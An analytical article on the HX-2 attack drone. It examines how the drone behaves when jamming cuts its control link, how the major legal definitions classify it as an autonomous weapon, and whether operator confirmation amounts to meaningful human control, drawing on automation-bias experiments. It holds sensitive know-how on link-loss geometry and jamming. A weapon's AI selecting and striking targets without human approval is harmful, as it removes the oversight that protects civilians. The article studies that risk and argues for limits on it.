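| Flight to the area | Navigates by camera and map | It returns to the last point of contact |
| Search | Looks for the reported truck | It returns to the last point of contact |
| Confirmation | Shows the truck it has found and waits for approval | It returns, because no approval has arrived |
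| Dive | Follows the truck and steers into it | It completes the attack |

Brünjes did not distinguish between the stages before confirmation, so the table applies his rule to all of them. The drone presumably tolerates short interruptions, since turning round at every dropout would make long flights impossible. Helsing's product page for the control software, *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, describes networking that copes with a deteriorating connection. Helsing has not published how long contact must be gone before the drone treats the link as lost.

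The link can also fail in only one direction. A jammer beside the truck drowns out the commands arriving at the drone, but may not disrupt the video reaching the operator's distant antenna. The operator could then see the truck and approve the attack without the approval reaching the drone. This is fairly harmless before approval, because the drone doesn't attack without it. During the dive, the operator might see a family walk up to the truck but be unable to stop the attack.

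### Turning back

Flying back helps because it moves the drone away from the jammer and closer to the antenna sending its commands. In the earlier example, with that antenna 40 km behind the drone and an equally powerful jammer 1 km ahead, the noise was 1,600 times stronger than the commands. After the drone flies back 4 km, the distances are 36 km and 5 km, and the noise is only about 52 times stronger. Directional antennas and changes of frequency are much more likely to overcome this weaker jamming.

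Once contact returns, the operator can reassess the situation, change the mission or choose a new target, according to Ukrinform. Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), another report from the press day, adds that a human must then decide again whether to attack.

Retreating uses up the battery. With a range of 100 km and a target 60 km away, the drone has 40 km to spare. If it flies 4 km back and 4 km forward again each time, it can make at most five attempts. Neither report explains what happens if the drone never regains contact. It might circle until its battery runs out and then come down somewhere with its warhead on board.

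The rule also gives the enemy a way to stop an attack. A strong jammer around an ammunition depot could turn away every drone whose operator had not yet confirmed a target. Operators could avoid this by confirming the target before the drone enters the jammed area. Brünjes seems to have had this in mind when he said, as Resilience Media reported, that human approval requires more space between the target and the decision.

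A target is harder to judge from farther away. To a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 7 m truck appears about 65 pixels long at 180 m but only about 6 at 1.8 km. A zoom lens would help, but Helsing has not published the camera's details. Even so, jamming encourages operators to approve a strike earlier, when they see the target less clearly and the drone has farther to fly without them.

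### Carrying on after confirmation

Reports of the press day differ on whether the drone completes an approved attack without a link. Ukrinform reports that it does, but doesn't quote Brünjes saying so. Calibre Defence reports only that the drone's terminal guidance can hit the target even if the data link fails. Resilience Media reports only that a drone that loses contact aborts the attack and returns, and mentions no exception for attacks the operator has already approved.

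Taken literally, the Resilience Media version would mean that the drone cannot attack without a link, even if a human has already confirmed the attack. Its statement that a human must decide "again" could suggest that losing contact cancels an earlier approval, but the earlier decision could also be the order to launch. The journalist was summarising a heated discussion about human control and may have left out the exception for confirmed attacks.

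Later accounts from Ukraine support Ukrinform's report. The crew that DW visited in 2026 said the drone flies on autonomously once the pilot has confirmed the target. DraftIDF, summarising a video by Ukraine's state outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the HX-2 completes its attack even if jamming cuts the radio link entirely.

Other drones also continue toward their targets after losing the control link. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, a video feed that Russian forces intercepted showed a small Ukrainian drone locking onto its target and continuing after the signal failed.

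Helsing's drones may have lacked this function for at least part of 2025. The disputed German ministry presentation described some of the drones' AI as missing. According to Zona Militar, that AI was meant to fly the drone when its operator temporarily lost the connection. If the presentation was right about the drones tested that autumn, a drone that lost its link would probably have missed, even after confirmation.

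### Three seconds and thirty seconds

How much control the operator loses depends on how long the drone flies without a link. At 220 km/h it covers about 61 m a second, so it is some 180 m from the target if the link fails three seconds before impact, and about 1.8 km away if the link fails thirty seconds before.

In three seconds, a truck at 40 km/h moves 33 m, and a passer-by walks about 4 m. Terminal guidance can follow the truck. A crew that wanted to surrender would hardly have time to open the door. Even with a perfect link, an operator could do little in that time, because they would have to notice the change, understand it and react before a command could reach the drone.

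In thirty seconds, the same truck can drive 330 m, far enough to leave an empty field and stop outside a house. A passer-by can walk 40 m to reach it, or the crew can get out and surrender. An operator with a working link would have time to see any of this and call off the attack, as the law of armed conflict sometimes requires. Without the link, the drone would have to detect the change and break off the attack by itself. Neither Brünjes nor Köhler is reported to have described such a function.

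Both intervals are realistic even without jamming, because the ground blocks the link when the drone flies low. Without a relay, a drone 60 km from its antenna loses the link at a height of about 130 m, three seconds before impact in a 45-degree dive. Soldiers in the UNITED24 video gave the HX-2's range as up to 88 km. At that distance, the drone loses the link at about 330 m, almost eight seconds before impact in a 45-degree dive and about 31 seconds before impact in a 10-degree dive.

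A steep dive therefore keeps the operator in control for longer, and Calibre Defence notes that the HX-2's design allows steep approaches. If the link fails before the dive, the drone would be without operator control for longer. At its cruising speed, it would need more than a minute to cover 1.8 km.

### When the target disappears from view

Suppose the operator confirms the truck as the target, the link fails, and the truck then drives into the wood, where terminal guidance can no longer track it. The drone could fly on to the truck's last seen position, turn back, or search for the truck and attack once it had identified a match. This last option would depend on re-identification, and no human could check the result.

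Köhler said a future version might learn to break off and attack again if a vehicle hid behind smoke, so at the time of his briefing the HX-2 probably could not abandon a dive and start a new attack by itself.

But his example concerns only the last moments. A drone that loses its target a kilometre earlier has time to turn round, and under the return rule the HX-2 can abort a mission without an order. It is unclear whether losing sight of the target also makes the drone turn back once the operator has approved the attack.

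The drone's behaviour depends on what the operator's approval covers, which Helsing has not published. Ukrinform describes the drone completing a strike after the operator has authorised it and the drone has locked onto the target. If the approval depends on that lock, it lapses when a targeted truck disappears among trees, and the drone needs new approval. If the approval covers the truck itself, it remains valid for as long as the software can find what it identifies as the same truck.

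Helsing also has not published a time limit for approvals or a limit on the area the drone may search. Without either, the drone could keep searching until its battery ran out. A drone that has flown 60 km of its 100 km range could continue for another 28 minutes at cruising speed. In that time, the truck's crew could unload the ammunition, take wounded soldiers on board and set off for a hospital. The software might then find the right truck even though the reason for attacking it no longer applied.

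A short time limit would reduce this risk. For example, an approval could expire once the target had been out of view for ten seconds. The drone would then lose some targets that a longer search would have found, so a customer might prefer a longer limit.

### How often the link fails

There is no public figure for how often an HX-2 loses its control link. Black, the crew commander who called the drone vulnerable to electronic warfare, did not tell DW how often this affects a mission. Kutielieva and Balachuk's summary of the Bloomberg report lists cut links among the setbacks that had reduced demand for the drones, but it doesn't give a rate either.

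Helsing's public reply, summarised in Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, cited hit rates and requests from Ukrainian units but gave no figure for lost links. In 2026, the company told DW that it was adapting the drones to constantly changing Russian electronic warfare. Brünjes had said a year earlier that battlefield conditions changed about every two weeks, so any figure would quickly go out of date.

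The soldiers in the UNITED24 video blamed faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss for the roughly 20% of their HX-2s that missed. If they were right, signal loss caused at most about one flight in five to fail. But the link may have failed more often, because a drone that lost contact after confirmation and still hit its target would count as a success. A hit rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the operator was still in control at impact.

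Many Ukrainian drones use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to stay in contact with their operators. In October 2026, a defence industry source told Rozouvan that the HX-2 does not depend on Starlink and can hit targets near Donetsk, where Russian jamming of Starlink keeps other drones away. According to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход*, a Ukrainian news report from the same month, the HX-2 uses its own closed control channel, whose characteristics are secret. Analysts at the outlet Defense Express, cited in the report, warned that independent sources could hardly verify such statements yet.

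Helsing's trial in Portugal, which ended on 14 October 2026, does not show what the drone does when it loses the control link, because the jamming the company reported there was of satellite navigation, not the control link.

### "Immune" to jamming

Brünjes told Ukrinform that a drone comes back if its operator loses contact with it. He acknowledged that jamming blocks radio or satellite signals in some areas. Helsing's website had advertised the HX-2 as immune to electronic warfare, which Ukrinform called "not entirely true".

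The claim of immunity is defensible for map navigation and terminal guidance, which rely on cameras. But as long as the drone needs a human's approval to attack, an enemy can prevent the attack by cutting the link early enough, so only a drone allowed to attack without approval could be fully immune.

Journalists have interpreted Helsing's claims differently. Rozouvan, in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*, took immunity to include attacks without a link, while New Atlas took it to mean that an operator could control the drone without a continuous data connection. An operator could do that over an intermittent link, but not while the link is down. Euromaidan Press' *Try and try again! Ukraine’s AI drones defeat Russian electronic warfare* (2025) credited even the older HF-1 with identifying and striking targets after communications had failed. Two months later, Ukrinform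 reported that Helsing was withholding such a function from Ukraine.

According to the product text quoted in Wccftech's *Helsing Claims Its HX-2 AI Drones Would Deter a Land Invasion*, the drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets "even without a signal". This claim can be read in three ways, which differ on whether it conflicts with the rule that a human approves every attack.

- **The text describes a capability that Helsing has switched off.** The drone could attack alone, but customers such as Ukraine receive it with that function disabled or left out.
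- **The text describes confirmed attacks only.** The drone re-identifies and engages a target that its operator approved before the signal failed. The word "re-identify" fits this well, but "search for" fits only if it means looking again for a target that has disappeared.
- **The text contradicts the rule.** This would be the right conclusion if Helsing delivered drones that searched for and attacked targets without approval while promising that a human made every decision to attack.

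The most likely explanation is that the capability exists but is switched off, which is what Brünjes described. Ukrinform asked him whether a drone that had lost its signal could continue the mission, find the target and strike it by itself. He answered "Technically, yes," but said Helsing was not implementing this for Ukrainian forces "at this time". None of the accounts from Ukraine describes an HX-2 attacking without approval, so there is no good evidence of an outright contradiction.

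Brünjes gave a moral reason for the restriction, saying that the drones were operating over Ukrainian territory. According to Resilience Media, he had seen targets near the front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and he wanted a human to make the decision in such places.

His answer leaves open how much the drone could decide on its own. The question was about "the target", which could mean the truck in the original report. In that case, a human would have chosen the truck and ordered the launch, but nobody would have checked whether the drone had found the right truck. A drone that attacked any military truck it came across would be making much more of the decision itself. Brünjes did not say whether the HX-2 could do both.

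## Do existing definitions make it an autonomous weapon?

Under most current definitions, the HX-2 is not an autonomous weapon when it attacks a target that an operator has confirmed, even if the control link fails before impact. It would be one if it chose and attacked a target by itself. The definitions are unclear about cases where the drone has no link, loses sight of a confirmed target, and must find it again.

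### The definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has one of the shortest definitions of an autonomous weapon: "weapons systems that select and engage … one or more targets without human intervention" (quoted in Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). This definition covers some weapons that armies already have.

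The US Department of Defense defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. Sari, a professor of international law, cites the version of 25 January 2023 as the current one. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

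Britain has no current definition of an autonomous weapon, but in 2022 the government declared that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objects in *New UK position on autonomous weapons* that this phrase "could mean almost anything", because the government did not explain how to assess it. Britain's previous definition was much narrower. It covered only systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", according to Enemark's *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*. Even an HX-2 that found and attacked tanks by itself would not have met that definition.

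Germany had no official strategy on autonomy in weapon systems when the political scientist Frank Sauer wrote *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* around 2022. The paper uses a working definition that he considers common ground among experts, in which humans delegate the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets to a machine. At UN talks in August 2026, Germany said that the international definition should be broad.

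Those talks produced the newest text, a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems that a UN group of government experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, so neither Germany nor Britain blocked it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the opening of the description, which is in paragraph 25. It covers weapons and technical components "operating together" as one system. The system must be "capable" of finding and identifying a target, choosing it and attacking it with loss of life, all "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

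The paragraph also has an exclusion that matters a great deal for the HX-2. In the June draft that Sari quotes, a system falls outside the description when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Chair explained shortly before the adoption that a "specific group of targets" in the final version means one that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if people name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack.

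The Chair called the paragraph a working characterisation, and it does not bind states by itself. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had praised an earlier draft as "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it. The final text added the words about loss of life, although several delegations had feared this would narrow it. The addition makes little difference to the HX-2, whose warheads can kill a vehicle's crew. The Chair explained that "capable" also covers the manner of engagement, so the drone would still fit the description if it struck an empty truck.

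### Select, identify, engage, intervene

Most of the disagreement is over the word "select." In 2015, the ICRC used it to mean "search for or detect, identify, track" a target, which covers nearly everything that happens before an attack. Others use it only for choosing between possible targets. Suppose a drone finds four vehicles, classifies two as army trucks and picks one of the trucks. In the ICRC's sense, the drone was selecting from the start of its search, while in the narrow sense it selected only when it picked the truck.

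Sari argues that even an autonomous weapon never selects a target entirely by itself, because people first decide what kind of target it should look for. He therefore thinks it is more useful to ask which tasks the operator does and which the system does.

"Identify" can mean establishing what kind of thing an object is, or that it is one particular object. NATO's targeting procedure requires the second kind of identification just before an attack, when the crew must make sure that the object in front of them is the approved target. The HX-2 uses automatic target recognition to determine what kind of thing an object is, and re-identification to determine that it is a particular object.

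The UN experts took "identify" out of their text and later put it back. Some feared that, with the word restored, a weapon that selected and engaged targets could escape the description if a human had identified them. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the Chair added a subparagraph to address this concern. Under it, setting the characteristics of possible targets in advance does not take a weapon out of the description.

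"Engage" is fairly widely understood to mean carrying out the attack, which includes steering into the target, so the HX-2's terminal guidance performs part of the engagement by itself in every attack. But the definitions from the ICRC, the Pentagon and the UN experts all join their verbs with "and", so a weapon must also select its target without a human to count as autonomous. If autonomous engagement were enough, every homing missile would be an autonomous weapon.

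An operator intervenes when they do something the attack depends on, such as approving the target. Under the US definition, a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, so merely being able to stop an attack does not count as intervening. An HX-2 that attacked unless its operator pressed a stop button within ten seconds would therefore be autonomous, even with a human on the loop.

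The US definition also depends on when the weapon counts as activated, but this makes little difference for the HX-2. If launching the drone activates it, the operator's confirmation is a further intervention, so the drone is not autonomous. If the confirmation activates it, the operator has already selected the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous.

### The four cases

The table shows whether the HX-2 would count as an autonomous weapon under each definition in a given attack. For Britain, it shows whether the attack would probably lack appropriate human involvement. For Germany, it uses Sauer's working definition.

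| Definition | Confirmed attack, link intact | Confirmed attack without link | Re-identification after confirmation, without link | Unconfirmed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | No | No | Disputable | Yes |
| US directive | No, semi-autonomous | No, semi-autonomous | Probably semi-autonomous | Yes |
| Britain, 2022 | No | Depends on context | Depends on context | Probably yes |
| Germany (Sauer) | No | No | Disputable | Yes |
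| UN experts, 2026 | No | No | Probably not, if it seeks only the confirmed target | Yes |

In a confirmed attack with the link intact, the software may have found the truck, classified it and put a frame around it, and so done much of the selecting in the ICRC's broad sense. But it cannot attack until the operator approves, so a human has intervened between the search and the strike. None of the definitions depends on how carefully the operator looked at the picture, though this matters for whether their control is meaningful.

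If the link then fails, the answer stays the same, because the operator has already selected the truck, the drone only engages it, and none of the definitions requires contact until impact. The British test is harder to apply, since the appropriate amount of human involvement may differ between an empty field and a village street. It may also depend on how long the drone flies without a link, so three seconds might pass the test when thirty would not.

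Re-identification is harder to classify. Suppose the operator confirms a green truck, the link fails, and the truck drives into the wood. When the drone next sees a green truck, it has to determine whether it is the same one. One could argue that the drone selects nothing, because the operator chose the truck and the software is only searching for it. But the software compares several candidates and picks one, which is what selecting ordinarily means. If it picks the wrong truck, the drone attacks something that no human chose.

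The second argument becomes stronger the longer the truck is out of sight. A truck driving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 3 square kilometres after two minutes, and about 79 after ten. If there is one similar truck for every 10 square kilometres, the drone will on average have to rule out fewer than one other candidate after two minutes, but about eight after ten.

The US wording is the most lenient here, because a semi-autonomous weapon only has to be "intended" to engage what the operator selected. An HX-2 that hit the wrong truck would still be semi-autonomous. The UN exclusion probably covers the drone too, since the operator determined a specific target. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a debate in which Ireland called this exclusion a loophole. The Irish delegate argued that the operator's assessment becomes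 less reliable the longer and farther a system operates afterwards. Brazil had proposed wording to deal with this, which Panama described as a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The Chair later explained the exclusion without mentioning a time limit.

The exclusion for groups could also cover a drone that chooses its target from within a group. If an operator confirms a column of ten trucks before the link fails, the drone may have to pick one by itself. By the Chair's explanation, this choice would not make the drone a lethal autonomous weapon system, because the column is a specific group that a human determined. Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each truck. The ICRC and several other delegations supported that change, but the Chair was still explaining the original word order shortly before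 adoption.

An attack in which the drone looks for any army truck and strikes the first one it finds, without a human confirming the target, is autonomous under every current definition. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, already works in a similar way. According to Sari, it searches a set area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library and attacks a match without human approval. Under Britain's 2018 view, even such an attack might not have counted as autonomous. Sari reports that Britain then distinguished between detecting a target by human-set parameters and selecting one by the system's own reasoning. An HX-2 programmed to look for trucks would arguably only be detecting them.

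The answer is less clear if the drone has orders to attack one particular truck. Suppose a reconnaissance crew reports an ammunition truck beside a wood, a commander orders a strike on it, and the HX-2 flies there, finds a truck and attacks without anyone confirming the target. The commander determined the specific target before launch, so the UN exclusion could apply, and under the US wording the drone could be semi-autonomous. A manufacturer could therefore remove the confirmation step and still argue that its drone was not an autonomous weapon, as long as each flight had a particular target. This is a serious weakness in the definitions, because the confirmation step lets a person catch the mistake if the drone has found a farmer's truck instead.

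### Older fire-and-forget missiles

Armies have long used missiles that home in on a target without further contact with the operator. With a typical fire-and-forget anti-tank missile, a soldier aims at a tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires. The missile then steers itself, so the soldier can take cover. Sari notes that the UN experts widely exclude weapons aimed at a preselected target from the definition of autonomous weapons, because these weapons refine their aim but do not select what to attack.

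The comparison works well when the drone loses its link after a human has confirmed the attack. In both cases, a human saw and chose the target but could not then call the weapon back. The time without control can also be similar. A missile flying at 200 m per second needs ten seconds to cover 2 km, while an HX-2 that loses its link 1.8 km from the target needs about thirty seconds at its top speed. If finishing such an attack were enough to make the drone autonomous, the missile would be autonomous too.

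Other missiles lock on after launch. According to a US paper quoted by Sari, the operator fires such a missile when they expect it to find the target they intend to strike. For example, a crew may fire an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals, towards an air-defence radar whose position they know. They do not see what the missile's seeker has found. The HX-2's operator normally has more control, because they see the target on the screen after the drone has found it.

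The comparison with a missile is weaker when the drone has to search. A missile has a short flight and can reach only what lies roughly ahead of it. At its cruising speed of roughly 85 km/h, an HX-2 with 40 km of range left could search for a lost truck for about 28 minutes. Sari points out that a missile also becomes more autonomous if its operators widen its search so that it may strike any member of a class within an area. Calling the HX-2 a kind of missile therefore does not settle whether it is an autonomous weapon, because that depends on how wide a range of targets it is free to find.

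Its recognition software is also harder to predict than an older seeker. A crew can describe fairly precisely which radar signal will attract an anti-radiation missile. Image recognition learns from examples, and nobody can list every picture it would mistake for a tank. The ICRC has warned that machine learning adds unpredictability to weapons whose users already cannot know exactly when and where the weapons will strike. This unpredictability matters less in the final dive, when the software only has to follow an object the operator has seen, and most if the software has to find the object again or choose one by itself.

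### The same drone with a different setting

Brünjes said the HX-2 could "technically" find and strike a target alone, so its category can depend on its software. If one HX-2 waits for approval before every attack and another with identical hardware attacks any vehicle its software scores as a tank, the first is semi-autonomous by the US definition and the second is autonomous. An inspector could not tell which was which from their components.

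Sauer expects that almost any weapon system will be able to perform the critical functions by itself "auf Knopfdruck" (at the push of a button), so he considers it pointless to define a fixed category of autonomous weapons. He would instead ask what the human does and what the machine does, when and where. A ban on cluster munitions can list the objects a state must destroy, but a similar list for autonomous weapons would either miss the HX-2 or cover drones whose operators approve every strike.

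The UN text addresses part of this problem by classifying systems according to what they are capable of. The Chair said that a system's intended purpose and main function do not matter, and that the group had considered proposals to include such criteria but had not adopted them. Helsing therefore could not exclude the HX-2 simply by saying that it had designed the drone for confirmed attacks. But it is unclear whether a drone is "capable" of something that its software currently blocks. If so, many drones with a camera and a processor might qualify, since new software could give them the same function. If not, the HX-2 would become a lethal autonomous weapon system when someone changed the setting.

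The exclusion also does not match the test of capability, because it depends on what people do in a particular attack. An HX-2 with its autonomous function switched on would fall outside the description while attacking a truck that its operator had confirmed, but within it if, on its next flight, it attacked a truck that nobody had chosen. The exclusion does not help classify drones when governments buy and export them, because the drones are not attacking anything at that point.

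How the restriction works therefore matters. If the software delivered to Ukraine lacks the function, Helsing would have to supply an update to add it, whereas if the function is only switched off, a customer with the right access might be able to turn it on in the field. Enemark argues that human control is less meaningful when an operator can hand a critical function to AI by flipping a switch, because choices are easier to change than engineered features. By that standard, an HX-2 without the function would be under firmer control than one with the function disabled, even if both had so far waited for approval every time.

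It may also be wrong to classify the drone on its own. The UN text describes a combination of weapons and components "operating together", and EJIL: Talk! notes that the members of such a combination can change from one attack to the next. Suppose a reconnaissance drone filmed a truck, Helsing's Altra software chose it as the target, and an HX-2 flew to the coordinates and struck it, all without a human decision. The combination would have identified, selected and engaged a target, even though the HX-2 itself selected nothing. Blocking autonomous attacks in the drone's own software would not prevent this if the drone accepted Altra's choice as an operator's approval.

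## Does the operator's confirmation amount to meaningful human control?

An operator's confirmation can amount to meaningful human control if the operator has a real chance to notice a mistake and the drone strikes soon after the confirmation. It falls short if the operator approves targets too quickly to check them, or if the drone has to search for its target again without a link. The definitions of an autonomous weapon do not settle this, because they depend on whether a person approved the target, not on how well that person could judge it.

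### Where the standard comes from

Article 36 (2016), the British campaign group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", explained it in a background paper by Richard Moyes for UN talks in Geneva. Moyes started from the premises that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicated a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. "Meaningful" refers to the threshold that such a person fails to reach. Moyes conceded that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would do as well, and that any such word stays vague until states agree on what control requires.

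Moyes proposed four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users. The users need accurate information about their aim, the weapon and the surroundings. A person must make a timely judgement and may need to be able to step in later. And there must be accountability, which should extend to those who build and maintain the technology. He also argued that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon becomes less predictable the longer it operates alone and the larger the area it covers.

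On 12 May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example to those where no civilians are present. It also called for effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

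These limits would not directly apply to an HX-2 that only completes attacks its operator has confirmed. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks onto a pre-defined target. But the reasons for the limits still hold, because an operator without a link to the drone cannot supervise it.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more exactly by setting two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant human reasons. If a crew's surrender is a reason not to attack, the surrender must be able to change what the system does. Tracing means that one can follow the outcome back to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and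 accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

On this account, an operator who approves a target without understanding the drone is not in control, but an engineer can exercise some control without being present. If Helsing's engineers made an approval expire once the target had been out of view for ten seconds, the drone would respond to a sound human reason, that old information is unreliable, even with no link to the operator.

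### Six tests

These sources suggest six tests for the HX-2. The table applies them to an attack on a truck that the operator has confirmed.

| Test | Link intact until impact | Link lost after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Information: does the operator know what the target is and who is near it? | Yes, if the video is clear | Only up to the moment the link failed |
| Time to judge: can the operator look long enough to disagree with the software? | Depends on workload | Depends on workload, and jamming adds pressure to approve early |
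| Predictability: does the operator know what the drone will do? | Mostly, because it follows an object the operator has seen | Mostly, while the truck stays in view; much less if the drone must find it again |
| Limits of time and area | The operator can end the attack | A few seconds in a short dive; no published limit if the drone searches |
| Power to stop | Yes, if the drone obeys an abort command and there is time to send one | No |
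| Accountability: does the result lead back to someone who understood the drone? | Yes, if the operator had proper training | Yes for the choice of target, less clearly for what changed afterwards |

An attack can fail one test and still be under human control. Moyes wrote that each element of control adds to the others, and that the ability to intervene may be necessary for systems that operate for longer periods. If the link fails three seconds before impact, the operator loses a power they could hardly have used, but if it fails thirty seconds before impact near a village, control depends much more on the confirmation. If the drone then loses sight of the truck and searches for it, the attack fails three tests together, those of predictability, limits and the power to stop. An approval given before the search does not give the operator meaningful control over whatever the drone hits after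 it.

Moyes also insisted that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. The drone Köhler hopes for, which would break off its dive in smoke and attack again later, is a hard case for that rule. Helsing could call the second dive a continuation of the first attack, so that it needed no new judgement. Article 36 warned against letting autonomy stretch "an attack" into something longer and wider, until one approval covers events that the person never considered.

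### Tallis and Kaspersen on delegation

There is a good case that confirmation is the moment that matters most for human control. Moyes treats the decision to activate a weapon as the point where all the information has to come together, and where any later investigation is likely to start. Once the operator has judged that the truck is the right target, steering the drone into it only carries out that decision.

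Benjamin Tallis, who represented Helsing in discussions with outside groups, made a broader version of this argument at a conference in Strasbourg on 12 May 2025. He said he was speaking for himself, but that his remarks would give an idea of where the company stood. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Pre 10* (2025), he described command and control as "the delegation of bounded autonomy to conduct particular tasks". Commanders train their subordinates, test them and then trust them. For many tasks, Tallis saw no significant difference between delegating to a junior soldier and delegating to a machine.

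He added that armed forces had done this for a long time. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on a radar, a targeting system and a missile that steers itself, and artillery crews fire at targets they cannot see. He also argued that modern weapons are far more precise than the bombing of earlier wars, so delegating to them can spare civilians.

The argument fits the final dive well, because "follow this truck and hit it" is a bounded task, but it does not fit a search without a time limit. The comparison with a subordinate also has a weak point, because an officer who sends a soldier to destroy a truck delegates some judgement too, and expects the soldier to hold fire if the truck turns out to be full of wounded people. Nobody has reported that the HX-2 can make such a judgement. The drone is closer to the missile in Tallis's other example, which leaves little time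 for circumstances to change.

Anja Kaspersen, a former director for disarmament affairs in Geneva, spoke at the same session for the engineers' association IEEE and rejected the idea that AI is a bounded tool. She said that it changes decision-making itself, shifting authority from experience and judgement "toward inference and correlation". Her main example was commander's intent, the purpose behind an order, which subordinates need to understand to adapt when circumstances change. She said such understanding is complex between people and nearly impossible between people and machines, because a system that cannot reason would have to infer what the commander wanted.

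Tallis replied that AI could restore commander's intent by freeing commanders to concentrate on the key decisions. He also said that newer AI can explain how it reached a result, which people cannot always do. Kaspersen answered that they might agree about the technology but not about its effects. She left the audience to consider whether a machine can carry out human intent in the way he described.

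Tallis and Kaspersen were largely talking about different stages of an attack. Tallis's examples begin after someone has chosen a target, while Kaspersen's objection is about how they choose it. By the time an HX-2 operator sees a frame around a truck, the software has searched the area, scored the objects and left out everything below its threshold. Tallis is right that a person decides and delegates the rest, provided the operator examines the truck independently. But if the operator mostly trusts the frame, the decision itself has changed, as Kaspersen argues. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise argues that the main risk is people's over-reliance on machines rather than autonomy itself.

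### How well people check a machine's suggestions

Psychologists use the term automation bias for this over-reliance, in which people follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's correct advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment, which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten partly or heavily obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

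People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about the technology: 20% among those with the least background, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. People therefore seem to become more trusting when they learn a little about AI and more careful once they know a lot. Changing an answer was sometimes correct, so these figures don't measure how often advice misled people.

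In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

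Suppose Helsing's software marked the wrong object in 2% of 6,000 attacks, or 120 times. An operator who approved everything would let all 120 errors through. Operators who erred as often as the public would let through about 22, and operators who erred as often as the cadets would let through about 10. The human check would be well worth having, but it would not catch every error.

The cadets' better result may come from their training, but they also knew more about AI and took the test three years later. Both groups had to commit to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas an HX-2 operator sees the software's mark first, which may make it harder to form an independent view. The experiment also did not test what people overlook when the software does not mark it, such as a school bus.

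People do much worse when they cannot check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played a simulated drone operation. They saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision on whether to fire a missile in 61.9%. Their accuracy was 72.1% before the robot spoke and 53.8% after it disagreed.

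In an experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants kept their answer in 98.8% of cases when a robot agreed with them, and they became more confident, although its agreement carried no information about whether they were right. The researchers did not try to replicate real targeting, and an HX-2 operator can see the video while deciding, whereas participants had to rely on memory. But if a truck is only a few pixels long on the screen, the operator cannot verify much either, and their situation is closer to that of the participants.

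Machines can also sway judgements about whose lives to risk. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in a dilemma. After the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer, about half of each group (20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the human). This gives Tallis some support, since people seem to defer to human advisers just as readily. But 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again when the adviser recommended the opposite, so whoever decides what a system recommends has considerable influence over its users.

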